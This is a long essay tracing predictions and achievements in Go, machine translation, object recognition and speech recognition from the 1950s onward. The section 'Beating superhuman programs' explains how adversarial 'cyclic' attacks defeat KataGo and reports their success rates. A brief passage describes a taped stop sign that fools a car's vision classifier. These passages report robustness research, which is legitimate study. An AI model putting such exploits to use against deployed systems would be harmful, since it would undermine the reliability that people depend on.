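In 1997 the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. The reporter repeated the remark in a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The P2 date is therefore 1997, and the forecast error is at least −81 years if the Lee match counts as the achievement. Hut was extrapolating from programs that he said a reasonably intelligent person could beat after a few months of learning the game.

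Specialists came closer. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, guessed around ten years, which was about a year too late. In 2014 Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the strongest, told Wired that a machine would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like to make predictions. His guess was eight years too late. Another prediction, a $1,000 bet, was about a much easier goal, beating the amateur John Tromp. Tromp won 4–0 in December 2010, then lost a rerun to Zen 3–1 just over a year later.

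Coulom's guess of three and a half stones in ten years implied gaining 0.35 stones a year, half the average rate since 1997, although the lack of progress since 2012 gave him some reason for caution. In January 2015, Grace looked at her chart of past progress in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) and judged Go programs "not yet superhuman, but getting close". AlphaGo beat Fan Hui nine months later. After that result became public in January 2016, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was "quite likely" within reach.

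Go therefore took half a century but still arrived earlier than people expected. The half century is counted from 1965, so it includes decades when a few amateurs wrote the programs and years when faster processors did not help. The forecast error depends only on what people expected when they made the forecast, and a long run of disappointments tends to make people expect later dates. Experts also judged how much progress remained by the methods they knew. Programmers only began to consider deep neural networks for Go late in 2014, months after Coulom spoke, and outsiders could not know how much effort DeepMind was about to put into them.

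### Beating superhuman programs

Later research casts doubt on whether Go programs hold up well enough to satisfy rule A3. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than any human. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It does not play Go well, but it leads KataGo to form a chain of stones that loops back on itself. KataGo misjudges the chain's safety until the attacker captures it. Human experts can learn this "cyclic" attack and use it without a computer's help. The same attack also worked against two other strong programs, but the attacker won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

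KataGo's developer tried to fix the flaw by adding examples of the attack to its training. The repaired program stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo needs only about 64 "visits", a measure of how much tree search it does per move, to play at a superhuman level. A new cyclic attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, in 27 percent at 65,536. Another attacker beat the stronger May 2024 version in 56 percent of games even at 65,536 visits.

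Tseng and colleagues then tried two repairs of their own. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker won 81 percent at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, so the repair did help when KataGo searched longer. The team also replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too.

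Whether Go programs still meet A3 despite this attack depends on what counts as ordinary conditions. The attackers trained by repeatedly querying KataGo's network, which no tournament player gets to do. But people can repeat the attack in a legal game on a normal board, and competitors normally prepare for an opponent's weaknesses. Nobody could try the attack on AlphaGo because DeepMind retired it after the Ke Jie match. The 2017 date therefore holds for conventional play, but on a stricter reading Go programs have not yet met A3.

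The best humans remain behind AI in conventional play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. Before the match, he put his chance of winning at about 10 percent and said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026, in Japanese) cites an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones against today's KataGo. If that is right, Shin might now beat that version of AlphaGo, which beat Lee. Three games are weak evidence, but professionals have spent ten years training with AI, so the standard set by "the best humans" in rule A3 changes over time.

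### The dates for Go

The last three columns give elapsed times in years. The shortest for Go is 18 years, from P2 to A1, because Hut's forecast came ten years after the Ing Prize began.

| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion-level Go | 1965, Good's article | 1997, Hut's forecast | 1987, Ing Prize | 2015, Fan Hui's defeat | 2016, Lee Sedol's defeat | 2017, Ke Jie's defeat (unmet if cyclic attacks count) | 28 | 19 | 52 |

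## Machine translation: from the 1954 demonstration to language models

People have to judge whether a translation is good, whereas the rules decide the result of a game of chess or Go. The date when machines learned to translate therefore depends on who judges the translations and how much of the text they see.

The mathematician Warren Weaver, of the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested using computers for translation in a letter to Norbert Wiener in March 1947. Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Weaver still sent a memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), to some 200 acquaintances in July 1949, which is the P1 date. He thought "perfect" translation almost surely unattainable and was pessimistic about literature, but he believed a machine could translate technical writing usefully, if inelegantly.

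Weaver proposed treating translation as code-breaking. A Russian article, he wrote, was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". He also proposed using nearby words to work out which meaning of a word was intended. A reader who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless, but can tell after seeing enough of the words on either side. Weaver wanted researchers to measure how many words were needed for different kinds of writing.

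### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters and officials in New York a computer translating Russian into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), describes a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The machine translated more than sixty sentences, including "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

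The rules relied on code numbers attached to dictionary entries. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the two words reversed. The entry for *mayor* carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the program swapped the two words. Other rules chose between two English meanings by checking a neighbouring word or ending, and some inserted or left out words.

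Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who led the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". His prediction gives a P2 date of 1954 and a deadline of 1957 to 1959. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough to handle 20,000 words.

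The demonstration was even narrower than these numbers suggest. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, points out that the 250 entries included word stems and endings, so the vocabulary held fewer than 250 complete words. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal." There were no negatives, questions or sentences with more than one clause. The developers wrote some dictionary codes specifically for the more varied sentences that impressed reporters.

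The program did run, and with a larger dictionary it could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same form. But it was not a small version of a general translator. When Georgetown received a grant in 1956 to build one, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Hutchins thinks one of Dostert's main aims was to attract research money, which he did. The 1954 demonstration is therefore too weak to count as A1, for much the same reason as Samuel's checkers win over Nealey.

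### Bar-Hillel's objection

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who organised the first machine-translation conference in 1952, argued before the 1954 demonstration that a translation system would have to give up either high accuracy or full automation (Bar-Hillel, 1953). He made a stronger argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

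In his example, little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. The reader knows these sizes without the passage mentioning them, but no dictionary or grammar of the time gave a computer that knowledge.

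Bar-Hillel was replying directly to Weaver. He agreed that enough context settles the meaning for an intelligent reader, but said that Weaver had wrongly assumed the same was true of a machine. A rule based on nearby words would not solve the problem either. A program that took "pen" to mean the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" appeared would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen."

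Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical". He replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would not be enough, because people infer endless further facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room, for example, also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine.

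Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how many ambiguities a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain, which looks like nearly complete success. But the last four words may take far more work than the first sixteen, and he expected that programs would never resolve a few percent of cases. He recommended that machines produce drafts for human editors.

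### The ALPAC report

In April 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began reviewing machine translation for the US agencies that funded the research. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect". The Georgetown project had needed human editors to produce useful output in 1962, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

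ALPAC cited a test in which people read Russian documents translated into English. In physics, readers of unedited machine translations were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. These results are poor, but people could still learn something from the machine translations. The technology may already have been a partial success by Weaver's standard, which was a translation that is inelegant but intelligible.

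The committee wanted to know whether machine translation was worth buying. It found no shortage of translators, since about 500 were registered for work in Washington and the US Employment Service there had no requests for a full-time translator. It also printed rough passages from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) considers this comparison a major flaw, because the newer systems were translating unprepared text, while the 1954 program only had to handle sentences chosen for it.

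Large-scale US funding stopped for about twenty years after the ALPAC report, but some research continued. Hutchins shows that several translation projects had already ended by 1964 and that work at the University of Texas continued until 1975, whereas a leading AI textbook quoted in Muehlhauser (2016) says the government cancelled all funding for translation projects. Hutchins also puts spending on US machine-translation research at about $12–13 million, compared with the $20 million ALPAC reported for translation and related subjects.

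ALPAC was right about the near future. The best long-range judgment in its report came from Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the knowledge it required.

### Learning from translated text

Around 1990, researchers at IBM returned to Weaver's idea of translation as decoding. Peter Brown and colleagues described the method in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). To translate a French sentence F, their program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(E) × P(F | E). The first term is the probability that someone would write E in English, which favours fluent sentences. The second is the probability that F would be the French translation of E, which favours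 sentences with the right meaning.

The program estimated the first term by counting word sequences in English text. It estimated the second from French and English records of the Canadian parliament, matched sentence by sentence. The records did not mark which words corresponded, so the program inferred the matches by repeated estimation.

A reader can work through the simplest version of the method by hand. Suppose there are only two sentence pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". At first the program treats each French word as equally likely to come from either English word in its pair. *La* appears with "the" twice, while *maison* and *fleur* each appear with it once, so the program estimates that "the" produces *la* with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. On the next pass, it uses its new estimates to assign two-thirds of *maison* to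 "house" and one-third to "the", and the estimate for *la* given "the" rises to 3/5. Further passes bring the estimates closer to the correct word pairings.

Statistical translation removed the need for linguists to write rules for every word and construction. In an early test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program produced acceptable translations of only 48 percent of 73 new French sentences. Later systems translated short phrases instead of single words, but they still had trouble when related words were far apart. They also needed large collections of translated text, which did not exist for most languages.

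Neural sequence models, which researchers developed from 2014, replaced the separate probability tables with one trained network. The network translates in four steps:

1. It converts each source word into a list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers to reflect the other words in the sentence.
2. Before writing each new word, it scores every source word for relevance to what it should write next.
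3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the lists of numbers.
4. It uses this average and the words it has already written to choose the next word.

The second and third steps are called attention. A source word with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Attention lets the network draw on a relevant word from anywhere in the sentence. Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the human translation more probable. In 2016 Google reported that its neural system made 60 percent fewer errors on average than its phrase-based system on isolated, simple sentences.

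General language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, most of it not paired with a translation, so they need fewer translated examples for each pair of languages. A user can ask in ordinary words for a translation, and the model can process a whole document before it starts translating.

Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and the rules of inference. Language models pick up much of that knowledge from text, including what usually goes in a playpen. His prediction that no "imaginable program" could determine the meaning of "pen" was too strong, though the warning about the last few percent has held up better.

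### Claims of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that they had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. The test sentences came from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems. Bilingual crowd workers saw the Chinese source and scored each translation from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. Translations from the best Microsoft systems scored about as well as those the team had commissioned from professionals.

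Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges, using only articles originally written in Chinese. When the judges saw single sentences, they preferred the machine's version for accuracy of meaning 50 percent of the time and the human version 41 percent, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version by 52 percent to 37. They found the human version more fluent in both conditions. Reading whole articles can reveal errors that single sentences hide, such as a name translated differently each time it appears.

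Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). Half the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, they found no evidence of parity. Professional translators also agreed with each other more often than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine translations.

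Both re-evaluations were small, with about 200 judgments per condition in the one by Läubli and colleagues. But their results agree, and the faults they identified were in the design of the original test. Microsoft's result gives a reasonable date for A1, since its system matched professionals under conditions its developers chose, but the result does not satisfy A2.

A better candidate for A2 came in 2019, when WMT's judges rated some systems as equal to or better than humans at translating news. Toral (2020) retested three of these results with more context and more proficient judges, and rejected all but parity from English into German. Even that result is doubtful. Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in translations by the leading systems of 2020, with the full document available, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations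 from English into German.

The choice of judges matters because crowd workers have a consistent bias. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found, like earlier research, that they tend to mark down human translations that depart from a reference version and to favour literal machine ones. A good translator should often translate freely, so crowd workers can give good translations lower scores than they deserve.

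### WMT since the arrival of language models

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists the titles of WMT's annual reports, in which the organisers give their own view. In 2023 they wrote that language models were "here but not quite there yet", and in 2024 that machine translation was "not solved yet". The 2025 report, by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*.

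That subtitle refers to saturation, when the best systems all score so high that a test can no longer separate them. For the 2025 round, Kocmi and colleagues chose more complex source texts and supplied them as whole documents. Professional annotators marked the errors in each translation. These changes answer most of the criticisms of the 2018 claim. A system that seemed to match humans on isolated news sentences might not match them on this harder test, even if the system had improved.

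The organisers also published an earlier ranking based on automatic scores. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that such scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a similar score to pick one. They treat human evaluation as more reliable. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on software for human evaluation, still listed the findings of the 2026 round as forthcoming.

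Good results in German or Chinese are weak evidence of how well a system handles languages with few digital texts to learn from. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) found that the languages usually chosen for multilingual tests make language models look better on low-resource languages than they are. This is a form of survivorship bias, since the languages easiest to test are often those with the most data.

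Literature also remains difficult. Weaver had excluded it from his goal, and Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of an acceptable machine translation of a real literary work. He was too pessimistic. In a 2018 study of novels translated from English into Catalan, Toral and Andy Way found that native speakers judged between 17 and 34 percent of a neural system's translations to be as good as a professional's, depending on the book. But in 2024, Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger found that published human translations of literature were consistently better than those by language models, which were more literal. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

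### The dates for translation

The row below sets the goal as translating as well as a professional, which is more than Weaver asked for. Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, installed a Georgetown system at its laboratory in Italy in 1963, so someone who accepts rough but usable technical translation could say that Weaver's goal took only 14 years.

Dostert's forecast is hard to score for the same reason. He predicted useful translation in some technical fields, and ALPAC found in 1966 that this had not happened for general scientific text. His error is therefore at least +7 years from the later end of his range. In 1977 the Canadian program METEO began translating weather bulletins from English into French, but it covered only one field and one language pair, while Dostert had said several. If we measure to the 2019 result for German news, the error is +60 to +62 years, although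 that holds him to a higher standard than he set.

For P3, the row uses the experiment in ALPAC's report that scored human and machine translations on the same scale. Starting instead from 2006, when WMT began its yearly comparisons, would shorten the wait for A1 from 52 years to 12. A3 remains unmet because machines have not shown professional quality across languages and kinds of text, so its elapsed time, counted to 2026, is a minimum. The last three columns give years.

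| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 (shortest) | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-quality translation | 1949, Weaver's memorandum | 1954, Dostert's forecast | 1966, ALPAC's evaluation | 2018, Microsoft's Chinese–English result | 2019, English–German news (disputed) | Not reached | 52 | 65 | More than 77 |

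## Object recognition: from the 1966 Summer Vision Project to ImageNet and after

Object recognition means naming the things in a picture. In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the AI group at MIT, wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a plan for the group's summer workers. Their programs would first divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", a step Papert called figure-ground analysis. The programs would then describe the shape and surface of each region. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

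Under the schedule, the group would start in July by analysing easy scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with plain faces and a plain background. In August it would try the same shapes with more complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then objects like tools and cups. Papert gave no date for naming whatever objects appear in an ordinary scene.

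### The story of the one-summer project

Popular accounts describe a more ambitious project. In the caption to the xkcd web cartoon *Tasks*, Marvin Minsky, who led the AI group with Papert, assigns "a couple of undergrads" to make a computer identify objects and expects them to finish by the end of the summer. Computerworld told much the same story and concluded that the job had taken 50 years longer than expected.

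Szeliski's standard textbook *Computer Vision* (2022) traces the story to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, which Margaret Boden cited in her own history in 2006. In Crevier's version, Minsky told one undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. Szeliski points out that Papert wrote the project's memo and that the work involved a group of students. Not all of them were undergraduates. Leslie Lamport, later a famous computer scientist, had earned his first degree six years earlier. He wrote a memo that summer, *Summer Vision Programs*, but has since written that he doesn't remember it.

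Papert's goal in the memo was also more modest than the story suggests. He wanted to build "a significant part of a visual system", wording that the computer-vision researcher Matthew Turk stresses in a mailing-list post, *50 years of computer vision* (2016). Turk recalls Minsky telling a class that the group was "not so naïve" and had put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. This is Minsky's own defence, reported second-hand, but the memo supports it.

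The group did underestimate the problem, though. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) says that MIT programs were already using a camera to build towers of clearly lit blocks in 1965–1966, so part of the July goal was within reach when Papert set it. Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968) describes a later version that could sort blocks by size or stack them as high as possible. But in 1973 MIT's vision system still handled only flat-faced objects with uniform surfaces, which excluded the balls and cylinders planned for July 1966 and the cups planned for August.

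The 1973 proposal was bolder than the 1966 memo. It listed several milestones, and Minsky and Papert said they would be surprised if any took as long as three years. In one, a person would tell a computer in everyday English to find a faulty diode on a circuit board, without having a diagram of the board, and a mechanical arm would replace the diode. In another, the machine would make a cup of instant coffee.

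### Why rules for naming objects failed

Papert's plan for recognising a cylinder shows the difficulty of object recognition. A program would find connected regions with a roughly constant surface, list their properties, and compare the lists with stored patterns. The pattern for a cylinder had one smooth, convex face and another with two straight, parallel edges and two curved, parallel edges.

This pattern fits a can standing on a table in even light. If the can points at the camera, only a circle is visible. A shadow may split its side into two regions, and a cup in front may hide one of the edges. A programmer can write extra rules for each of these cases, but other kinds of objects are harder than cylinders. A bar stool and an armchair are both seats, but they share little that a list of edges would capture.

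Szeliski gives a more general reason: vision is an inverse problem. Physics determines what picture a scene will produce, but many scenes can produce the same picture. Suppose a camera records the strength of the light on a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. Dark paper that reflects 20 percent of the light gives a reading of 80 when the light has strength 400. White paper that reflects 80 percent gives the same reading when the light has strength 100. A program can't tell from the reading alone which paper it is. People can usually tell because they take account of shadows and the paper's surroundings.

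### Learning the features

By the 2000s programmers had largely given up writing a pattern for each object. They wrote formulas for features, such as the directions of the edges in a small patch of the picture, and a learning algorithm worked out which combinations of features went with which name. A convolutional neural network learns the features too. It works in four steps:

1. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. With weights of −1 and +1, a row of pixels with values 10, 10, 80, 80 gives 0, 70, 0, which marks the edge in the middle.
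2. It does this with many filters and often keeps only the strongest result in each neighbourhood, so that moving an object slightly makes little difference.
3. It applies further filters to those results. Later filters respond to combinations of edges, such as a texture or a wheel.
4. It turns the last set of results into a probability for each name.

Training sets the weights and produces filters like the edge filter in the first step, so nobody has to write them. Using the same filter everywhere helps the network recognise a cup in any part of the picture. But the network has to learn about different lighting, angles and kinds of cup from examples, so it needs a great many labelled pictures.

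LeNet, a convolutional network, was reading handwritten digits in 1998, 14 years before the same method succeeded at object recognition. The delay was largely due to a shortage of pictures and the slow processors of the time.

### ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under nouns, was first presented at a conference in 2009. An annual contest using ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories began the next year. A program could make five guesses about each photograph and was wrong only if none matched the label. This "top-5" rule allows for photographs that contain several things, such as a dog on a sofa, when the label names only one.

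The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won with 15.3 percent, almost 11 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 16.4 percent, AlexNet's error without training pictures from outside the contest.

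This lead was a smaller break with the past than people often suppose. By the 16.4 percent figure, the error rate fell 9.4 points in a year, after falling 2.4 points the year before, which is about four years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts was looking for jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress, so AlexNet did not qualify. However, the two earlier contests are too few to establish much of a trend.

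Other teams soon adopted convolutional networks. Google's 2014 entry, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7 percent. Early in 2015 a Microsoft team reported 4.94 percent and a Google team 4.8 percent, both below the 5.1 percent usually given as the human error rate. That December the Microsoft team reported 4.49 percent for a single network, ResNet, and 3.57 percent for several networks combined.

### One person's error rate

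The human error rate of 5.1 percent comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. The contest's organisers had him and one other person learn the categories and take the test. Karpathy practised on several hundred pictures before labelling 1,500 from the test set. The other person labelled 258 and got 12 percent wrong.

Karpathy's sample was also small for such a close comparison. With 1,500 pictures, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.1 points, so his true error rate could plausibly be from 4.0 to 6.2 percent. All the single-network results of 2015 fall within that range. Only the combined Microsoft system was clearly ahead of him.

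About 37 percent of his mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, compared with 7 percent of GoogLeNet's. In another 24 percent, he had apparently not realised that the right name was among the 1,000 options. The test therefore measured knowledge of an odd list of names as well as the ability to recognise things.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares these results with those of untrained people. Five people tried the task without a time limit and scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. AlexNet passed the median in 2012 and ResNet passed Karpathy in 2015, so AI Impacts concludes that machines took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. Comparable progress in chess and Go took decades by its similar measures.

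The three-year interval depends on which people machines are compared with. It shrinks to one year if it starts when machines beat the best of the five untrained people, in 2014. It also shrinks to about a year if it ends when they beat the second trained annotator, because the best program of 2013 had an error rate slightly below that annotator's 12 percent. By any of these measures, machines crossed the range of human performance within about three years of entering it. But 46 years had passed between Papert's memo and AlexNet, so almost all of the wait came before machines could match an untrained person.

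### New photographs and corrected labels

A program can do well on a test partly because its designers have spent years tuning programs to that test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this by collecting a new set of photographs, ImageNetV2, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on a single guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the programs that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones, which suggests that the improvements were real even though the original scores were too high.

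The new pictures might have been harder. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues tested this in 2020 with five trained people, after checking which labels could reasonably apply to each of 40,000 pictures. The people did equally well on both sets, while every program did worse on the new one. Only the latest programs matched the best of the five people overall. When the team left out animals and other living things, people were still ahead. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, gives the scores as 99 percent for the median person and 95 percent for the best program. The programs had caught up overall by doing better on species and breeds, which Karpathy had also found hard.

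Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. Allowing five guesses per image reduces the effect of these errors, but a lead of less than one percentage point still means little on a test with so many of them.

The worst results came from ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019. They paid people to photograph household objects at home from set angles, in unusual positions (such as a chair lying on its side) and in rooms where the objects did not belong. Programs that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. Such scenes sometimes occur in ordinary life, so the result is strong evidence that the systems of 2015 did not satisfy A3.

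Much of the weakness came from the training pictures. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One version scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, the same as an older ResNet, but it scored 72.3 percent on ObjectNet, where the ResNet scored 32.6.

MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that researchers there believed people outperform programs in real applications, even when the programs do well on test sets designed to be difficult. They argued that nobody had measured how hard the pictures were for people, so a high score might only mean that most of the pictures were easy.

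Vision systems also fail when someone deliberately tampers with an object. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a stop sign with a few pieces of black and white tape on it, which a vision system for cars classified as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign, a mistake no human driver would make. Someone had placed the tape to fool the program, so the example is weaker evidence about everyday accuracy than ObjectNet is. Brooks accepts that the new networks brought "fantastic advances to image labeling" but denies that they solved vision.

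### Simple visual tasks in 2025 and 2026

Current vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can name most everyday objects. Their weaknesses are now clearer in tasks that require close attention to the picture. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues showed leading models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count features such as the stripes. The models averaged 17 percent correct, and most of their wrong answers were the correct count for the unaltered version. They seem to have relied on what is usually true of the object.

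*BabyVision*, a benchmark from January 2026, has 388 questions on basic visual skills such as following a line through a tangle or finding a matching shape. The best model tested, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, while adults averaged 94.1 percent. Companies have released several stronger models since then, so the best current systems may score higher. Neither test is mainly about naming objects, but both are relevant to Papert's other goals, since a program that miscounts stripes has not described the surface correctly.

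### The dates for object recognition

Some parts of the 1966 plan took much longer than others. Programs could find and describe plain blocks by 1968. Szeliski wrote in 2022 that programs could outline most people and objects in a photograph "with moderate success", and his example is a system from 2017, so 2017 is a reasonable A1 date for separating objects from their background in ordinary photographs. As for full descriptions, he thought programs still could not explain a picture as well as a two-year-old. The results from 2025 and early 2026 suggest that detailed description was still unreliable.

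Naming objects has the best record. AlexNet met A1 in 2012. ImageNet's categories include hammers and coffee mugs, so that result also covers the tools and cups that Papert had scheduled for August 1966. The row dates A2 to 2015, when networks passed the human score on the contest's own measure. A reader who wants a better measurement of human accuracy could choose 2020, or say that people were still ahead on objects even then. A3 remains open because no test has shown that machines match people across the full range of ordinary conditions.

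In this row, P1 is 1966, the date of Papert's memo. Turk prefers to date the start of computer vision to Lawrence Roberts's 1963 thesis on recognising solid shapes, which would add three years. P2 is 1973, when Minsky and Papert stated how long they expected success to take; Papert's earlier August schedule was only a work plan. Their upper limit of three years gives a deadline of 1976. For the visual part of their goals alone, the forecast error is +36 years to AlexNet or +39 to the systems of 2015.

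P3 is the start in 2005 of Pascal VOC, a recognition contest that preceded the ImageNet contest. Measured from the start of the ImageNet contest instead, the wait for A1 is two years rather than seven. The last three columns give years.

| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 (shortest) | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming everyday objects in photographs | 1966, Papert's memo | 1973, Minsky and Papert's proposal | 2005, Pascal VOC contest | 2012, AlexNet | 2015, networks pass the 5.1 percent human figure (disputed) | Not established | 7 | 42 | More than 60 |

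## Speech recognition: from digit recognisers to human-parity claims

Speech recognition, or turning spoken words into text, has a longer history than object recognition. Its results are also easier to score, since anyone with an accurate transcript can count the words a machine got wrong.

In 1952 researchers at Bell Laboratories built a machine that recognised single spoken digits. That year is the P1 date, which is another generous choice because recognising ten words falls far short of following a conversation.

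John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese article that borrows the letter's title, summarises his argument. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner who speaks fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that people hear very little of what others say and guess the rest, so a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called the research a deception and a waste of money. Bell Laboratories stopped its work on speech recognition, and a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it a few years later.

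### The ARPA programme and Harpy

In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year programme on speech understanding. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). His advisers recommended 1,000 words instead, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year and intended to pay for another five years.

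The advisers wrote down specific targets. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, compares them with the results of Harpy, his group's best program. A semantic error in the table means the program got the meaning of an utterance wrong, so a transcript with a wrong word could still pass.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
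|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic errors | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of that |
| Deadline | Five years | Demonstrated in September 1976 |

Harpy met every target in the table, but ARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years. The National Research Council explains that nobody had settled the test details at the outset. Researchers argued about how the teams had run the tests, and some ARPA managers believed that the programme had failed.

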